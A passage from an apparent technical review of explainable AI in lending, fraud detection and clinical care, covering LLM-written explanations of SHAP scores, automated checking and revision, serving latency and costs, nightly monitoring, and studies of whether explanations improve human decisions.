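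He and Martens started with 100 texts, each covering four variables, from datasets that included credit, diabetes and stroke. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, two revisions reduced the number of texts with errors from 30 to 3. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100% and value accuracy from 99.0% to 99.8%. The improvement is partly due to poor initial drafts, since they deliberately used the worst of four batches.

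The next table shows how many of the 100 texts still had errors after two revisions, depending on what the note contained.

| Model | Note names the error | Note also gives the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 |

The weaker writers needed to be shown the right answer, while Claude and GPT-5 could find it in the original prompt. Some of Claude's nine remaining errors are false alarms, where the checker marked a correct order as wrong. This can happen when a text calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", because even a careful reader may not know which is meant to be larger. When Claude received the vaguer notes, it often rewrote such sentences to state the order outright, which made them easier to check.

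He and Martens also let five models read each text and vote on its contents. With the simpler notes, voting reduced Claude's remaining errors from three to one, but DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 15. DeepSeek read difficult texts best, but weaker models could outvote it.

All these counts come from the checker, so a mistake it misses is neither corrected nor counted. In an earlier test that He and Martens cite, a similar checker missed no mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues manually reviewed their own checker's reading of 100 texts and found it fully correct for 94. For a lender, a checker like that is good enough to catch most errors but not to guarantee that a particular letter is correct.

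Editing for style can undo the corrections. When He and Martens added a model that suggested ways to improve the flow, 28 of Claude's 100 texts still had errors after two revisions. The suggestions included grouping all the favourable points, which changed their order of importance, and reversing an effect to fit common sense. Style edits should therefore come before the last check.

### A clinical version

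*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to intensive care patients with acute heart failure. The system predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. A language model with 14 billion parameters then explains the prediction using the SHAP scores, the patient's notes and a list of clinical thresholds. To limit invented details, fixed code prepares the parts of the prompt that list the scores and the patient's measurements.

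The system also uses SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, which raised the AUC of the four prediction models tested from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. But part of this information enters the models as strings of numbers that people can't interpret. The explanation can only treat these numbers as a single item, so a clinician can't learn what that part of the prediction depends on.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated 30 explanations from the same patient data. The variables mentioned accounted for 94% of the total size of the main scores, not counting the unreadable part, but only 72% of the required items had the right name, value and direction. Some mismatches may come from sampling error, because the team compared each text with a slightly different estimate of the scores than the one in its prompt.

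The main result is that the written explanations scored 0.807 for quality, compared with 0.558 for a plain list of SHAP scores. Another language model gave these ratings, and no clinician took part. The explanations and the list were rated almost the same for faithfulness, at 0.761 and 0.753. A list of SHAP scores should be almost perfectly faithful to them, so the judge probably didn't measure faithfulness very well. The gain came from other qualities, such as how well a text seemed to help a clinician make sense of the case.

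The language model's output included made-up details despite strict instructions. Output from a smaller model, with four billion parameters, sometimes listed the patient as receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when neither was in the data. A hospital could catch that error with a value check, since the patient's record lists every drug given.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

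A text can pass every check and still give the wrong reason, because the checks compare it only with the scores. He and Martens assume that the SHAP scores describe the model correctly. But path-dependent SHAP, for example, can make either income or debt the main reason, depending on how the trees are laid out. A letter naming income could therefore pass or fail the checks, even though the lender's decision would be the same.

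The scores can also describe the model accurately while obscuring what happened to the applicant. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a record of earlier defaults ranked 16th of 17 model inputs. The loan grade, which already reflected the applicant's credit history, ranked second. A letter based on the scores would therefore mention the grade but omit the defaults that had lowered it. Such a letter would probably also be too vague for Regulation B, so the lender would have to explain how it set the grade.

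Language models also add explanations of their own. In the German letter, Claude wrote that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion". That may be true of borrowers in general, but the scores contain nothing to check it against.

### What writing and checking cost

The next table uses the bulk prices that Van den Bulck and colleagues list and assumes 2,000 input tokens and 350 output tokens per text. They chose Grok 4.20 as their checker because it comes from a different supplier, and language models tend to favour text from their own family.

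| Step | Model | Cost per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $5,600 |
| Writing | GPT-4.1 | $3,400 |
| Writing | Mistral Large | $760 |
| Writing | GPT-4o mini | $260 |
| Writing | Ministral 14B | $240 |
| Checking | Grok 4.20 | $2,700 |

Checking a text costs about half as much as writing it with Claude, but more than ten times as much as writing it with GPT-4o mini. A lender that pays for checks therefore saves little by using the cheapest model, especially since more of that model's texts will need revising. The lender may still prefer a small model for privacy, since it can run one such as Ministral on its own machines without sending applicants' details to an outside company.

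*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gives a much lower estimate, suggesting that the checks take microseconds and need no language model. That is realistic for comparing a list of claims with the scores. But a program also has to work out whether a sentence means that income raised or lowered the risk. Both Antwerp teams (Van den Bulck and colleagues, and He and Martens) used a language model for that.

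Across all five versions of He and Martens' system, repeated checking and revision cost an average of about 2.1 euro cents per text with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.12 cents with DeepSeek, on top of the cost of the first draft. Voting by five models raised this to 6.4 and 0.4 cents. For a million refusals, the added cost would be between €1,200 and €64,000. If a text still fails after two revisions, the lender can send fixed sentences from a table instead, at almost no cost. With Claude's failure rate of 3 in 100, about 30,000 of the million applicants would receive those.

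## Producing explanations inside a live service

Most explanation methods are too slow to run while a customer waits for a payment to go through, so a live service usually makes the decision first and produces the explanation afterward, in time for anyone who needs to read it.

### A card payment

Suppose a customer pays €900 for a laptop online. The bank's system collects the input variables, such as the number of purchases on the card in the past hour, runs the model and compares the score with a threshold. Only these steps have to finish before the bank answers. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) reports that systems from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, typically take 2 to 3 milliseconds. Some clients allow at most 200 milliseconds for 99.999% of transactions. Stripe, a payment company, says in *How we built it* that its Radar system assesses more than 1,000 characteristics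 of a payment in under 100 milliseconds.

Fast methods can produce an explanation within the time allowed for scoring. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank that uses an XGBoost model with 87 input variables to score 4.2 million card payments a day. The bank's 200-millisecond limit covers both the score and the explanation, which is realistic for a tree ensemble.

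In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) timed each stage of a simulated system for instant bank transfers. The system explained only the 98 of 2,000 payments that raised an alert. 99% of payments took under 8 milliseconds, including any explanation. Collecting the input variables often took longer than running the model. An explainer trained to imitate a slower method took a median of 2.4 milliseconds per case, compared with 576 milliseconds for the slower method. The slower method alone would have taken almost three times the 200 milliseconds that Abolfadl allowed for the whole decision.

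A live service can return a score first and add slower explanations afterwards. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Royal Bank of Canada's system for cheques that businesses deposit after hours. The system scores a batch of clients in two to three seconds. A separate program checks for new scores every ten seconds and adds SHAP scores, the trading partners that most affected the risk and a few sentences from a language model. The bank can put a hold on a deposit without waiting for these explanations. The timings come from test environments and the data are synthetic, so the results don't show how the system would handle real traffic.

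Some work can run overnight instead of in the live service. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) proposes a fraud model that takes under 6 milliseconds, including the time to compute its SHAP scores, and a slower model that searches the day's transfers for fraud rings each night.

### A hospital alert

Hospitals usually have more time. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego use COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Every hour, COMPOSER collects each patient's test results, vital signs and other data, and estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. If the data look too unlike the training data, it marks the case as indeterminate.

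The system writes the score and its main reasons to the patient's record together. If the score is high enough, an alert with the reasons appears when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can then notify a doctor, or record that treatment is under way or that there is no sign of infection. There were about 235 alerts a month, so an explanation method that took a minute per alert would run for about four hours a month. The hospital's constraint is delay rather than throughput, because the reasons must be in the record when the nurse opens it.

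| When | Card payment | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Collect inputs, score, approve or block | Collect inputs, score, compare with the threshold |
| Within seconds | Explain alerts and store the result | Write the score and reasons to the record |
| Overnight | Search for fraud rings, check a sample of explanations | Check input data and a sample of explanations |

Both services need a plan for failures. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch was available 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, which means it was unavailable for about 29 hours. If the language model in the Canadian system takes too long, fraud officers get the explanation as structured data without sentences. If the SHAP calculation fails, they get only the risk score. That is sensible for a decision about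 a hold, but the screen should show that the reasons are missing. A lender would have to stop a refusal notice from going out without reasons.

### How long people will wait

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anyone would consider it. Speed and cost ranked lower, but either could stop a project. One participant said that without a budget it "will simply not fly", and another said that call centres watch how many requests they send to a model.

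How long people would wait depended on their job. A participant working on systems not tied to live transactions was happy to wait overnight. Investigators of financial crime had one to three days to clear a case. Customer service staff had strict time limits, and one participant thought nobody would use a model that took an hour. Investigators can therefore wait for a slow, careful explanation that would be useless in customer service.

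Regulation shaped these views. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial system without explanations would not get approval. Two participants said European supervisors do not allow neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making, which seems to conflict with the European bank's use of XGBoost to block card payments. The participants may have meant a narrower set of decisions, such as lending. The sample leans towards European institutions, and with twenty people the study can show how professionals reason about these trade-offs but not how common each view is.

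### How many workers a service needs

The average number of busy workers, meaning processors that each produce one explanation at a time, is

$$\text{busy workers}=\text{cases per second}\times\text{seconds per explanation}$$

A service that makes 1,000 decisions a second and takes half a second to explain each one needs 500 workers for the explanations. If only 2% of decisions raise an alert and the service explains only those, it needs 10 workers.

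Ten workers is the bare minimum. Cases don't arrive evenly, and with only ten workers the service has no spare capacity to clear the queue that builds up at busy moments. The next table assumes that cases arrive at random and that explanation times vary around half a second. It also shows what happens if a fraud attack raises alerts from 20 to 100 a second for one minute.

| Workers | Average wait, normal traffic | Longest wait in the attack | Time to clear the backlog |
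|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps growing | 4 minutes | Never |
| 12 | 0.11 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 15 | 0.01 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 | Under 0.001 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

Two extra workers are enough for ordinary traffic, but even doubling the number leaves some analysts waiting over a minute during an attack. Moving a case to the front of the queue when an analyst opens it costs less than adding workers.

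Twenty alerts a second comes to 1.7 million a day, far more than people could read. If 100 analysts each review 50 cases a day, they need 5,000 explanations, which one worker process can produce in 42 minutes. A payment firm can therefore use a slow method for every case a person opens, and store a fast explanation for the alerts its system handles automatically.

### Choosing cases for the slow method

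The simplest rule is to explain only alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) looks for people who let criminals move money through their accounts. It calculates SHAP scores only for customers above the alert threshold or among a fixed number of top cases, then passes the ten largest of 280 scores to a language model. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) proposes running SHAP only on transactions that look unusual enough, to keep latency below 50 milliseconds.

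A service can save more by using the slow method only where the fast one is likely to be wrong. Paes and colleagues worked this out in 2024 for learned explainers, using the predicted error *s*(*x*) of each explanation:

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}\phi_{\text{fast}}(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le t\\ \lambda\,\phi_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{slow}}(x) & \text{if } s(x)>t\end{cases}$$

The operator chooses what share of cases should get only the fast explanation, and the method sets the threshold *t* to match. With a share of 90%, the service with 20 alerts a second would send only two a second to the slow method, which would keep one worker busy instead of ten.

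The other cases get a weighted average of the fast and slow scores, because the slow scores are estimated by sampling and so contain some error. Suppose the fast scores have a mean squared error of 0.04, the slow ones have 0.01, and the errors are unrelated. Giving the fast scores a weight *λ* of 0.2 reduces the error to 0.008, lower than either alone. In the restaurant review where the learned explainer missed "not amazing", the combined method highlighted the phrase and cut the error from 0.31 to 0.07.

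### Uncertainty gating

In March 2026, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using the model's uncertainty about its prediction instead of the explainer's error. They measured how much the trees of a random forest disagree, or how much a neural network's output varies when parts of it randomly switch off. This is much cheaper than most explanations. If measuring uncertainty takes *m* model runs, an explanation takes *d*, and the service skips a share *ν* of cases, the cost relative to explaining everything is

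$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu)$$

With 50 runs to measure uncertainty, 5,000 for a LIME explanation and half the cases skipped, the cost falls to 51%.

The data were four tables describing wine, dry beans, rice grains and proteins in *E. coli* bacteria, with 7 to 16 input variables each, and a set of tomato leaf photographs. None came from finance or healthcare. The team added noise to the inputs and checked whether the explanation still ranked the variables in the same order. As noise increased, uncertainty rose and stability fell, with a correlation below −0.6 in nearly all settings and exactly −1 for the leaf images.

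These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each one compares averages at a few noise levels, so any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases will have a correlation of −1. A better test grouped individual cases by their uncertainty before adding noise. On the wine, bean and rice data, the most uncertain cases clearly had the least stable explanations.

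The next table shows the gain from skipping the more uncertain half of cases. Stability here is the rank correlation between explanations with and without noise.

| Data | Random forest, TreeSHAP: all cases | Certain half | Neural network, LIME: all cases | Certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

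Skipping helped in five of the six comparisons. But the test mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty after adding the noise, so part of the gain probably comes from skipping the noisiest copies rather than the hardest cases.

### The cases that most need an explanation

Skipping explanations for uncertain cases may leave out the ones people need. The model's confidence helps decide whether the European bank blocks a suspicious payment or sends it to an analyst, so analysts probably see many of the unclear cases. At 1,000 payments a second, skipping the most uncertain 10% would leave out 100 a second, five times the number of alerts. A lender can't skip any uncertain cases, because an applicant who narrowly failed has the same right to reasons as anyone else.

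Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain cases to a more thorough method, but they didn't test whether that improves the explanations, and their results give reason to doubt it. TreeSHAP's explanations were unstable because the model itself behaved differently after a small change to the input. Too little sampling wasn't the cause, because TreeSHAP is already exact for a given way of treating absent inputs. A slower method would therefore only describe the model's behaviour more precisely.

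A slow method is therefore useful when the explainer is uncertain, which is the kind of uncertainty Paes and colleagues predict. When the model is uncertain, it is better to warn the reader that the reasons could easily change, an option Mikriukov and colleagues also mention. The warning may need to be prominent, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that analysts rated explanations less clear and were less confident in their decisions when the model was less certain.

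Extra computation can also improve an uncertain prediction if it brings in new information. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER. Risk scores above 0.75 raise an alert directly, while scores from 0.5 to 0.75 go to the language model, which looks for signs of sepsis and similar conditions in the clinical notes. About ten scores a day were sent on this way, so the hospital could switch on the expensive machine running the language model only when needed.

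In a live test that showed no alerts to staff, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25% to 58%, and the system still caught 71% of sepsis cases. However, the counting method makes the result look better than it is. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first.

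### Checking explanations every night

A learned explainer can get worse without anyone noticing, because its scores still add up to the prediction. To catch this, a service can recompute the scores for a random sample of cases with a slow reference method. It can then compare the two sets with two measures that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used, the average squared difference between the scores and the overlap between the top reasons. Hwang and colleagues needed 9.6 seconds a case for KernelSHAP. At that speed, one graphics processor would take 2.7 hours to check 1,000 cases.

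A larger sample lets the check detect smaller problems. Suppose the two methods normally agree on the top reason in 90% of cases, and an alarm goes off below 87%. Chance alone would set it off about one night in eight with a nightly sample of 100 cases, but only once every few years with 1,000.

The normal level of agreement also depends on how the explainer treats absent inputs. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' tests, the top reason matched the reference 80% of the time on average when the explainer filled in absent values from all records, and 63% when it used similar records. The reference must use the same treatment and background data as the explainer, or the check will report disagreements that are not errors. A service should also sample alerts separately, since 1,000 random payments would include only about 20 alerts.

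Abolfadl's results show how such a comparison can mislead. His learned explainer picked out related payments that had raised the risk. Its top five overlapped with the slow method's by 90%, even though the rank correlation between the two was −0.04, which suggests almost no agreement. Neither figure meant much, because the typical case had only one related payment to choose from. He recommends publishing the number of candidates alongside such scores.

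Other kinds of monitoring don't replace this check. Staff at UC San Diego track whether the median of each input stays within its usual range, and measure COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks, but Boussina and colleagues report no similar check on the reasons shown to nurses. Xu and colleagues suggest an alarm for any statistically significant shift in a key input. In a large payment system, that alarm might go off constantly, since Ozechi found such shifts in more than half of the variables in every later period of his card data. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* relies on experts' ratings to monitor faithfulness, but an expert who sees only a plausible text can't tell whether it matches the model.

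### Versions and records

An explanation depends on the model, the background data and the explainer, so a service should release all three together under one version number. A change to any of them needs a new version number, even if the change looks technical. Abolfadl converted a trained tree model to ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the number of alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. The new format used less precise arithmetic, and many scores were very close to the alert threshold of 0.0004. Before releasing a new version, a bank should run it on past cases and compare the decisions and top reasons, not just the average score.

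To reproduce an explanation later, a firm needs to store:

- the exact input values that the model received
- the score, the threshold and the decision
- the version number and any random seed
- the contribution scores and the text that the reader saw

The input values matter most, because a later calculation may not give the same ones. A count of purchases in the past hour changes with every new payment, and the program that calculates it may have had a fault. Abolfadl's automated tests found three such faults that code review had missed, including one that made every account's first payment look like its second. If the model received a wrong value, the explanation has to use that same value, because the decision was based on it.

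The system saves the explanation at the moment of the decision, and each log entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it. If anyone changes an old record, the codes stop matching from that point on. Storing the explanation's text also matters because even fixed templates can produce faulty sentences. One template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" for a draft report to the authorities.

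Storage needs are small by comparison. For the European bank, 87 input values and 87 scores at four bytes each take up about 700 bytes per payment, or 3 gigabytes a day. Firms differ in how long they keep such data. Stripe's *Risk insights* says the company stores the risk factors for each payment for up to six months. A business that might have to defend a decision after that needs its own copy.

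## Whether explanations help fraud analysts and clinicians

Storing an explanation with every alert helps a bank's analysts only if the explanations lead to better or faster decisions. Researchers usually test explanations with formulas because experiments with people are slow and expensive.

### What the automatic measures calculate

The deletion test removes a case's input variables one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the model becomes unsure. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculate it as

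$$\text{deletion}=1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

Here *x*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the case without its top *k* variables, and *H* is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the predicted risk is 0% or 100% and 1 when it is 50%. Suppose a model uses three variables, and the entropy starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 as they are removed. The entropy has then completed 75%, 87.5% and 100% of its full rise, so the score is 0.125. If an explanation ranked the variables in reverse and the entropy rose to 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, the score would be 0.54. A lower score is better. The insertion test puts the variables back in order of importance and measures how quickly the entropy falls, so a higher score is better.

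Both tests need a substitute for each removed value, so they can favour explanations that treat absent inputs the same way. They also measure the model's certainty instead of its prediction. If a refused applicant's long employment counted in their favour, removing it would make the model more certain of the refusal, so an explanation that correctly ranked employment highly would score worse.

Sensitivity compares the change in the scores after a tiny change *ε* to the input with the change in the prediction:

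$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\|\phi(x+\varepsilon)-\phi(x)\|_2}{|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}$$

The small constant *δ* prevents division by zero. Suppose the loan applicant's scores move from 0.15 and 0.25 to 0.18 and 0.21, while the predicted risk moves from 0.60 to 0.59. The scores moved by 0.05 and the prediction by 0.01, so the sensitivity is about 5. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

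Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few variables, and agreement compares a fast explainer's scores *φ̂* with those of a slow reference method:

$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\|\phi\|_1}{\|\phi\|_2},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2,\qquad \text{recall@}k=\frac{|\hat T_k\cap T_k|}{k}$$

The sparsity ratio is 1 if a single variable accounts for the whole score and 4 if 16 variables share it equally, so a lower ratio means a more concentrated explanation. *T<sub>k</sub>* is the set of top *k* variables from the slow reference method, and *T̂<sub>k</sub>* is the set from the fast explainer. Good agreement between the two sets shows only that the fast explainer reproduces the reference method's results, including any faults.

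### The Feedzai experiment

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared such measures with people's judgments. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But their main result is unlikely to help sell explanations, and they released the records of all 3,735 reviews.

The 37 participants reviewed cases from five datasets, covering card fraud, German credit, home-equity loans, income and maternal health. The screen showed a model's risk score, the case's data, a bar chart of the four largest contribution scores and short phrases generated from those scores. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Some reviews had no explanation, as a control. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts and 25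 had experience with Shapley-based explanations, so the sample is not typical of a fraud department.

The team trained explainers for eight ways of treating an absent input. This kept the speed and screen layout the same, so only the scores differed.

| What replaces an absent input | Top variable matches reference | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 90% | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
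| The variable's average | 83% | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 86% | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from one random record | 80% | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each value from a separate random record | 82% | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar records | 63% | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from an altered case with a different outcome | 53% | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
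| Values from records with model outputs in a chosen range | 90% | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The last three columns are odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The clarity ratios compare each treatment with the average explanation. If people called the average explanation clear 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.52 would mean they called the treatment's explanation clear 70% of the time, and a ratio of 0.57 would mean 46%. The confidence and accuracy ratios compare each treatment with no explanation. If people had strong confidence in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would mean they had strong confidence in 51% with the treatment.

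The study found no reliable effect of explanations on accuracy, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With the type of explanation people found clearest, the odds of being right could be between about 0.8 and 1.7 times the odds without an explanation. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right 76% to 87% of the time with this type. Explanations didn't reliably save time either, and those that used a zero baseline made the typical review 16% longer.

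Three treatments clearly raised confidence: the variable's average, similar records and altered cases. The explainer for altered cases gave a different top variable from its reference almost half the time, but people were more confident with its explanations than with none. Accuracy did not change, so the team sees a serious risk of automation bias in the higher confidence. A more direct test would count how often people follow a wrong score with and without an explanation, as some studies of clinicians have done.

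The three treatments that did best on the automatic measures were the ones people found confusing, and the only ones with clarity ratios below 1. Using zero gave the best deletion score, and drawing from a set range gave the lowest sensitivity. Restricting the records by model output gave the best insertion score and the most concentrated explanations. Across individual reviews, after adjustment for case difficulty and the participant's experience, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on few variables.

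Faithfulness still matters despite this result. Clarity and confidence are opinions, and a faithful explanation of a doubtful alert should make an analyst less confident. All eight treatments are recognised versions of the Shapley value, so the experiment didn't compare true explanations with deliberately false ones. But the result means a payment firm can't assume that analysts will understand the explainer with the best deletion score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such measures to debug explainers, and testing usefulness with people.

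### Written explanations and a placebo

Researchers can use a placebo to test whether an explanation's content matters. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) with texts that language models had written from SHAP scores. An earlier study had rated similar texts between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality. The readers in the new experiments were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

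The texts explained an XGBoost model's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The team collected 2,730 judgments on 60 test weeks in five experiments. The readers always had the forecast and the SHAP scores, so the table shows what the text added.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
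| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five explained examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The placebo was a text about a different week, and readers who saw it were right 45.8% of the time. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a text raises confidence. Their data don't quite support this, because the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance and the text didn't significantly raise confidence in three of the other experiments.

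The result for corrupted data matters more. The team replaced the previous weeks' consumption with values that were wrong for the season and ran the model again. The texts described the new SHAP scores accurately, and this made a bad forecast sound sensible. Readers with a text were more likely to call any forecast reliable, so they judged normal forecasts slightly more accurately but missed more of the bad ones.

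A lender could have the same problem if a fault recorded an applicant's income as zero, because a rejection letter that gave low income as the reason would still match the contribution scores. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, much as the sepsis system COMPOSER flags patients with unfamiliar data.

### Better accuracy without better judgment

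An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them recognise wrong advice. For yes-or-no decisions, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

where *a* is the share of advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice the person follows and *w* is the share of wrong advice they follow. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are right and a clinician follows 60% of them, whether right or wrong. They make 55 correct decisions, 45 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. If an explanation persuades them to follow 80%, they make 65 correct decisions, even though they now reject only five of the wrong recommendations. A useful explanation should raise *r* without raising *w*.

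In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied 240 people who judged used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice but not to reject more of the wrong advice. The team also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

### Trials with clinicians

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for explanations, from a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from text and images. A control group had no help. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

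Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still helped after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases in which GPT-4's help made a larger difference.

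| What radiologists saw | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

Where there is a range, the figure depends on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The reasoning helped compared with the list of five diagnoses, but hardly at all compared with a single diagnosis given without explanation. The list may have done harm by making those five diagnoses look like the only possibilities.

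In another study, most of the benefit came from the model's prediction rather than its explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's prediction. Adding an explanation, which compared parts of the image with earlier examples, reduced the error to 14.3 days and slightly raised confidence, but with ten people the difference in error could easily be chance.

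Some of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than without. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians could have gained more by following it more often. With explanations, they ignored the model's estimate when it was better than their own more than twice as often as they followed it when it was worse.

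### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

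A 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians by showing when a model has used the wrong evidence. Clinicians assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a normal model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. With explanations, the biased model still lowered it by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

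The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes showing clinicians explanations that highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in a model for diagnosing breathing problems. Most of the clinicians evidently didn't conclude that they should ignore the prediction.

Reviews of the field can give a more favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covered 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations.

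| What the study measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 |

Some of the reported improvements in decisions came from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. The review lists an improvement among neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 88.5%, but they reached 87.7% with the prediction alone, and the further gain from the explanation wasn't statistically significant. In the only live deployment among the review's eight most reliable studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. Over half of the 51 studies had a high risk of bias, mostly because few clinicians took part.

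Both studies with positive safety results used designs meant to make clinicians think before accepting the advice. One presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. In one of the two studies with negative results, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong recommendations. In the other, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy.

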